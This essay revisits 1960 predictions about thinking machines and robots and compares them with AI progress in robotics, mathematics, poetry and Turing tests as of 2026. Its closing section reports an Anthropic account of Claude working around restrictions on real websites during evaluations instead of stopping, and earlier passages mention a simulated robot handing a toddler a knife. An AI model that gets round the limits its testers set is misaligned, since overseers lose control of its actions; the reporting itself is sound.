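On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots directly from camera images and written instructions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced it as the company's most capable model of this kind. The best-known result came from a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each one in the right container, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini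 Robotics 2.5* (2026). A separate model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. Google DeepMind did not say how many attempts the robot made or how long they took, so it is hard to know how precise that figure is or whether the robot could keep up with the line. Sorting brackets is also a specific task, although the company tested the same model on more than 200 others, including tying bows on gift boxes.

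A better test of Shannon's "general" is to have a model that nobody designed for robots control one. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave leading language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes. The models learned from experience in a fairly literal sense, but their weights did not change, so the process was more like keeping a notebook than like what Samuel's program did.

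Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that language models now hold the top two places in its ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. The general computer has turned out to be useful for robots, as Shannon expected, but it arrived before the rest of the robot was ready. Playground also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

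Connecting the parts is a separate problem. When Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested language models on robots in July 2026, the models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a controller already trained to move the body. Perception can fail too. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models behaved almost perfectly when they only read about the situations, but as robots they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate does not indicate how often it would happen in a home, but it does show that a model can behave safely when it reads about a situation and still hand a child a knife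 when it controls a robot.

By the 1975 test, the specification is now largely met. Laboratories have machines with eyes, hands and a general computer that can take on unfamiliar tasks, about 50 years after Shannon's later deadline. Whether they are "not too far" from Robby depends on how much weight one gives reliability, since a household robot that succeeded only six times in ten would often break things.

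### How the forecast compares with others

Shannon was not unusually optimistic for his time. Muehlhauser went back to the original sources for many early forecasts, and several were at least as bold:

| Forecaster | Year | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 |
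| Claude Shannon | 1960 | Something "not too far" from the robot of science fiction | 1970 to 1975 |
| John McCarthy | 1963 | A fully intelligent machine | About 1973 |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 |

(McCarthy's goal comes secondhand, from a book of 1988. Good, a British mathematician, made his first estimate on the condition that somebody would build the brain within a century.)

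The forecasts that Simon and Newell published in 1958 make the best comparison, because most of them named events that other people could check. They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new theorem and write music of aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Simon still stood by this in 1964, when the best chess programs played at about the level of an advanced novice. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the chess forecast came true about 30 years late. Shannon's forecast was off by more, but it has been ridiculed less because it was vague.

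In 1960 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man could do, a forecast often quoted as hype. But in the same passage he said that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings. Shannon missed this distinction. He listed the hand as one of three parts and described progress on all of them as rapid. In 2026 language models do a great deal of office work while robots still have trouble working in kitchens, which is broadly consistent with Simon's remark.

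Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, whatever year the prediction was made. Their other well-known finding was that experts did no better than anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that this finding came from misreading a spreadsheet column that recorded how people reached their predictions as one that recorded who was an expert. In Armstrong's revised figures, AI researchers chose a date 10 to 25 years ahead 27 percent of the time and futurists did so 47 percent of the time, so the tendency is real but weaker among researchers like Shannon.

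Forecasts of robots have an even shorter horizon. Bhamidipaty and colleagues plotted published predictions of household and general-purpose robots in a chart titled "Robotics is always about a decade away". In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister said every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Shannon's forecast of 10 or 15 years fits this pattern. The poor record of these forecasts is a reason to distrust the next confident date, but it isn't proof that the robots will never come. Playground now calculates that, if the pace since September holds, the best system could within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test of real robots. That claim is far more precise than Shannon's, but it extrapolates from only three months of progress.

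Shannon later set goals for 2001 that were much easier to check. Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2024) quotes them from Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography, *A Mind at Play*: a program that became world chess champion, one that had a poem accepted by the *New Yorker*, one that proved the Riemann hypothesis, and one that picked stocks well enough to beat the prime rate by 50 percent. Deep Blue's victory came four years early, though it did not receive the title of world champion. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 25 years late, in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs, certified one in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All four goals are specific mental tasks of the kind he had wanted to get beyond in 1960, and none requires handling physical objects.

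## Whether machines can think: Selfridge, Wall and Wiesner

Wayne had asked the scientists whether machines can think. American Machine & Foundry Company printed their replies in its press releases, and the replies do not divide simply into yes and no.

Oliver Selfridge was convinced that machines "can and will think in our lifetime". They could not yet write good poetry or "deathless music", he said, but he saw nothing to stop them "in the long run". He thought nobody would ever find it hard to tell a man from a robot, and he wasn't worried about how machines would behave or about his daughter marrying one. A later documentary seems to reuse his interview. According to Video Highlight's summary of that documentary, the speaker expects computers to do things that people consider thinking, but not to behave like humans.

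Patrick Wall, who spent his life analyzing real brains, was "not at all convinced yet" that machines could think. He asked whether the machines could produce anything new, and he saw no possibility of their "stepping over man-made rules". He also thought people had to learn much more about what they meant by their own thinking before asking whether machines could do it. Wall was talking about the machines of 1960, and he never said that no machine could think.

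Douglas Ross agreed with Selfridge that a machine could behave intelligently, but he put the chances of an electronic Euripides or a "transistorized Tolstoy" at "infinitely negligible". He may have said this partly to reassure writers, since he had just said that his Western did not show that authors were "being pushed into oblivion".

Jerome Wiesner stayed undecided, though Wayne kept pressing him for an answer. He showed Wayne things machines did that looked like thinking, and left part of the answer to his colleagues. Caution was reasonable because, as the film's introduction explains, scientists knew very little about what thinking was, even though machines already did many things that people would call thinking in a human being.

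### The argument as it stood in 1960

The British mathematician Alan Turing had tried to avoid the problem of definition ten years earlier. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place, a question close to the original one. Typing hid the players' bodies and voices, which Turing thought had nothing to do with intelligence.

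Turing was partly answering the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that to equal a brain, a machine would have to write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Selfridge was closer to Turing, who cared about what a machine produced. Wall's interest in real brains put him nearer to Jefferson, who cared about what went on inside the machine, although Wall did not mention feelings.

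In a 1960 survey of attitudes toward intelligent machines, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation suggested comparing men and machines along many dimensions at once instead of looking for a single yes or no. Creative Computing (1977) gives the example that brains are alive and machines are not, a difference along one dimension that doesn't settle how they compare on the others. According to the same book, the answer to Wayne's question is no if thinking is by definition something only humans do, or if there is something mysterious at the heart of it, and yes if people are willing to settle the matter by experiment. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener told U.S. News & World Report (1964) that computers could definitely learn to improve their own performance, and that whether to call this thinking was "a terminological matter".

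Wall's demand for a definition therefore had some merit, but it fits badly with his other test, which is whether a machine can produce something new. If nobody knows what thinking is, it isn't clear why passing that test should prove that a machine thinks. The test is still useful, because people can apply it without agreeing on a definition.

Ada Lovelace had made the objection about rules in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Wiener disputed this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* in May 1960. He argued that machines can and do go beyond some of the limitations of their designers, citing Arthur Samuel's checkers program as one example. Samuel disagreed with him and largely shared Wall's view, although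 his program was the best evidence against it. In a reply that *Science* printed in September, a few weeks before the film showed his program winning, Samuel wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring the occasional malfunction.

### The novelty test and mathematics

The skeptic at the start of the film wanted "genuinely new things", but SAGA II's fifty different scripts were new only in the way that the order of a well-shuffled deck of cards is new. The philosopher Margaret Boden later proposed that a creative idea must be surprising and valuable as well as new. She also distinguished ideas new only to the person who has them from ideas nobody has had before.

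Mathematics is a good place to look for the second kind, since mathematicians keep track of open problems and can check answers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It holds that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

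The proof is new, and mathematicians had wanted one for 167 years. Wall might still have asked how much of the novelty came from Alpöge.

That is less of a problem with the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved the same month. The conjecture concerns shapes with flat faces and straight edges, in any number of dimensions, and how many edges an ant would have to walk along to take the shortest route between the two corners farthest apart. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that this number is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so the limit is three, and the ant has to walk along exactly three edges. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's proposal in 2010 with a shape that exceeded the limit by 5 percent. Mathematicians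 then asked whether a more generous limit, a polynomial in the two numbers, would always hold, and the model proved that no such limit does.

According to Huiberts, researchers had disagreed about what the answer would be, so the model was not filling in the details of something everyone already believed. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not said what instructions the model received or how much researchers guided it.

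Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes that AI is driving major results in all areas of mathematics, many of them on questions he had posed or studied. NEWSru.co.il's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении четырехмерного аналога гипотезы Пуанкаре с помощью ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional shape with the basic form of a sphere is smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

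Credit can be hard to assign. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his dealings with OpenAI and his own progress with Alpöge. Their work built on an approach that two other mathematicians had started.

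Outside mathematics the evidence is more mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the group's standard for its employees on any task, and on research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can try thousands of approaches to a proof and use a checker to reject those that fail, while no comparable checker exists for research reports. People also supplied the mathematical problems and had already decided that the answers would be worth having. Machines still meet Wall's standard, because he asked only whether they could produce anything new.

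### What learning does to "man-made rules"

Every line of the Riemann proof obeys the rules of logic, or Lean would have rejected it. A machine can therefore produce something new without breaking any rules, and Wall was wrong to treat novelty and rule-breaking as a single test. Human mathematicians also follow the rules of logic, and nobody considers that a fault.

His claim is stronger if he meant the rules by which a machine decides what to try. Ross and Morse had chosen all of those rules in SAGA II. But some machines of the time already worked differently. In 1955 Selfridge had described a program that people "taught" to recognize letters, according to History of Information's *Oliver Selfridge's Pioneering Program in Pattern Recognition*. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the Perceptron, a machine that sorted images with a grid of 400 light sensors. The New York Times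 headline was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies the signal from each sensor by a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 (say, for a square) if the total is high enough and 0 if it isn't. After each picture it changes its weights:

new weight = old weight + (correct answer − machine's answer) × signal

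If the machine answers correctly, the part in parentheses is zero and nothing changes. If it misses a square, the weight of every lit sensor goes up by one, so the machine is more likely to answer 1 for a similar picture. If it mistakes something else for a square, those weights go down.

People wrote the formula, and the machine always follows it. But nobody chose the final weights, which depend on the pictures. Language models take this much further. Training adjusts their weights so that they get better at predicting the next piece of a text, and later at solving problems correctly. People wrote the training procedure and selected the material, but they couldn't have written a rule for disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, because nobody knew how to disprove it.

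Turing anticipated this in his 1950 paper, which explicitly allowed for machines that worked but whose builders could not explain how, because they had built them largely by experiment. In a radio talk the next year, he compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island. The writer would not have enough paper, which stood for computer memory, and would not know what to write. Cheaper memory has since solved the first problem, and learning from data has largely solved the second.

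A machine's training procedure may determine everything it later does, given its data and any random numbers it uses. Someone could still defend Wall on that ground, but it is hard to see why it would matter for machines and not for people. Nobody chooses his own genes or upbringing, and the film had just spent a long stretch on the built-in knowledge of ducks and frogs. Turing made a similar point about originality when he wrote that nobody can be sure his own original work didn't simply grow from a seed that a teacher had planted.

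### Poetry, music and "our lifetime"

Selfridge was born on 10 May 1926 and died on 3 December 2008, according to doc.surf's *Oliver Selfridge*, so he was 34 when the film was broadcast. If "our lifetime" meant his own, the forecast is hard to defend. By 2008 computers had beaten the world chess champion and could find a web page in a fraction of a second, but each program did one kind of task, and few people would have said that any of them thought. Selfridge might have counted some of them as thinking, since he never said what would qualify.

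The forecast is more accurate if he meant everyone watching. A ten-year-old who watched the film would be 76 in 2026 and could ask a computer to explain a poem, fix a program or prove a theorem. But a viewer who was 40 that night would be 106.

The evidence on poetry is quite strong, though it came after Selfridge's death. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, mixed with imitations by a version of ChatGPT that was already old. The readers correctly identified the author as human or machine 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, readers rated the machine's poems higher on most qualities, including beauty and rhythm.

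Most of these readers were not experts, and Porter and Machery think they preferred the machine's poems partly because they found them easier to understand. A reader baffled by a T. S. Eliot poem may decide that a computer wrote it. The study is good evidence that machines can write poems that ordinary readers like, which is one reasonable meaning of "good poetry".

Expert readers are harder to please. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate the styles of fifty award-winning authors. Expert judges, who weren't told the source of each passage, strongly preferred the human writers when the models worked only from instructions and examples. They preferred the model after it was trained further on one author's complete works. The passages were only a few hundred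 words long, far shorter than *War and Peace*, and their style was borrowed. Still, the result makes "infinitely negligible" look like the least safe forecast about art in Ross's press release.

The streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos reported in 2025 that 97 percent of 9,000 listeners failed to sort three music tracks correctly into human-made and AI-made. A person guessing at random on each track would fail seven times out of eight, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds, but it does suggest that most people can't hear the difference. Whether AI can write "deathless" music is a separate question that no quick test can answer.

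### Telling a man from a robot

Selfridge's confident prediction that people would always be able to tell a man from a robot has proved wrong for text-only conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, the judges picked it over the actual human 73 percent of the time.

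Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. About 25 years after that date, judges testing GPT-4.5 were right 27 percent of the time.

The instructions made a great difference. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 passed for human only 36 percent of the time. So the experiment measured how well a model could act a part, and a model that answered truthfully when asked whether it was a machine would fail at once. The judges also had only five minutes, and a judge with an hour and some expertise might do better.

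Selfridge said "robot", however, and his joke about his daughter suggests that he had a body in mind. In that sense he is still right. Mercedes-Benz uses a humanoid robot to sort brackets, and nobody would mistake it for a human worker, even from a distance. Turing's decision to hide the players and have them communicate by typewriter now looks shrewd, because machines learned to write like people long before anyone could build one that looked and moved like a person.

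### Whether to worry

In 1960, Selfridge was unconcerned about how machines would behave, but Wiener was worried. Selfridge had studied mathematics under Wiener at MIT, according to Husbands in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*. In the *Science* article where he defended the originality of machines, Wiener also warned about it. He wrote that a machine may act so fast that people cannot step in before it has finished, so they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

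Samuel meant his reply to be reassuring. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that its conclusions follow from what people put into it. This doesn't fully answer Wiener, because the danger he described can arise without a will if people give a machine a slightly wrong goal and the machine is good at reaching it.

Fortune recounts how Burck, talking to computer scientists in 1964, came across fears of mass unemployment and even of the end of civilization. His own, milder warning was that managers would be tempted to hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. In 1966 Marvin Minsky wrote in Scientific American that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would completely change human aspirations, whether or not people kept control of those beings.

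In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude taking actions on real websites that nobody had meant it to take. In most cases Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The episode is a small example of what Wiener described, because Claude pursued its tasks more reliably than it respected the limits the testers wanted it to work within.
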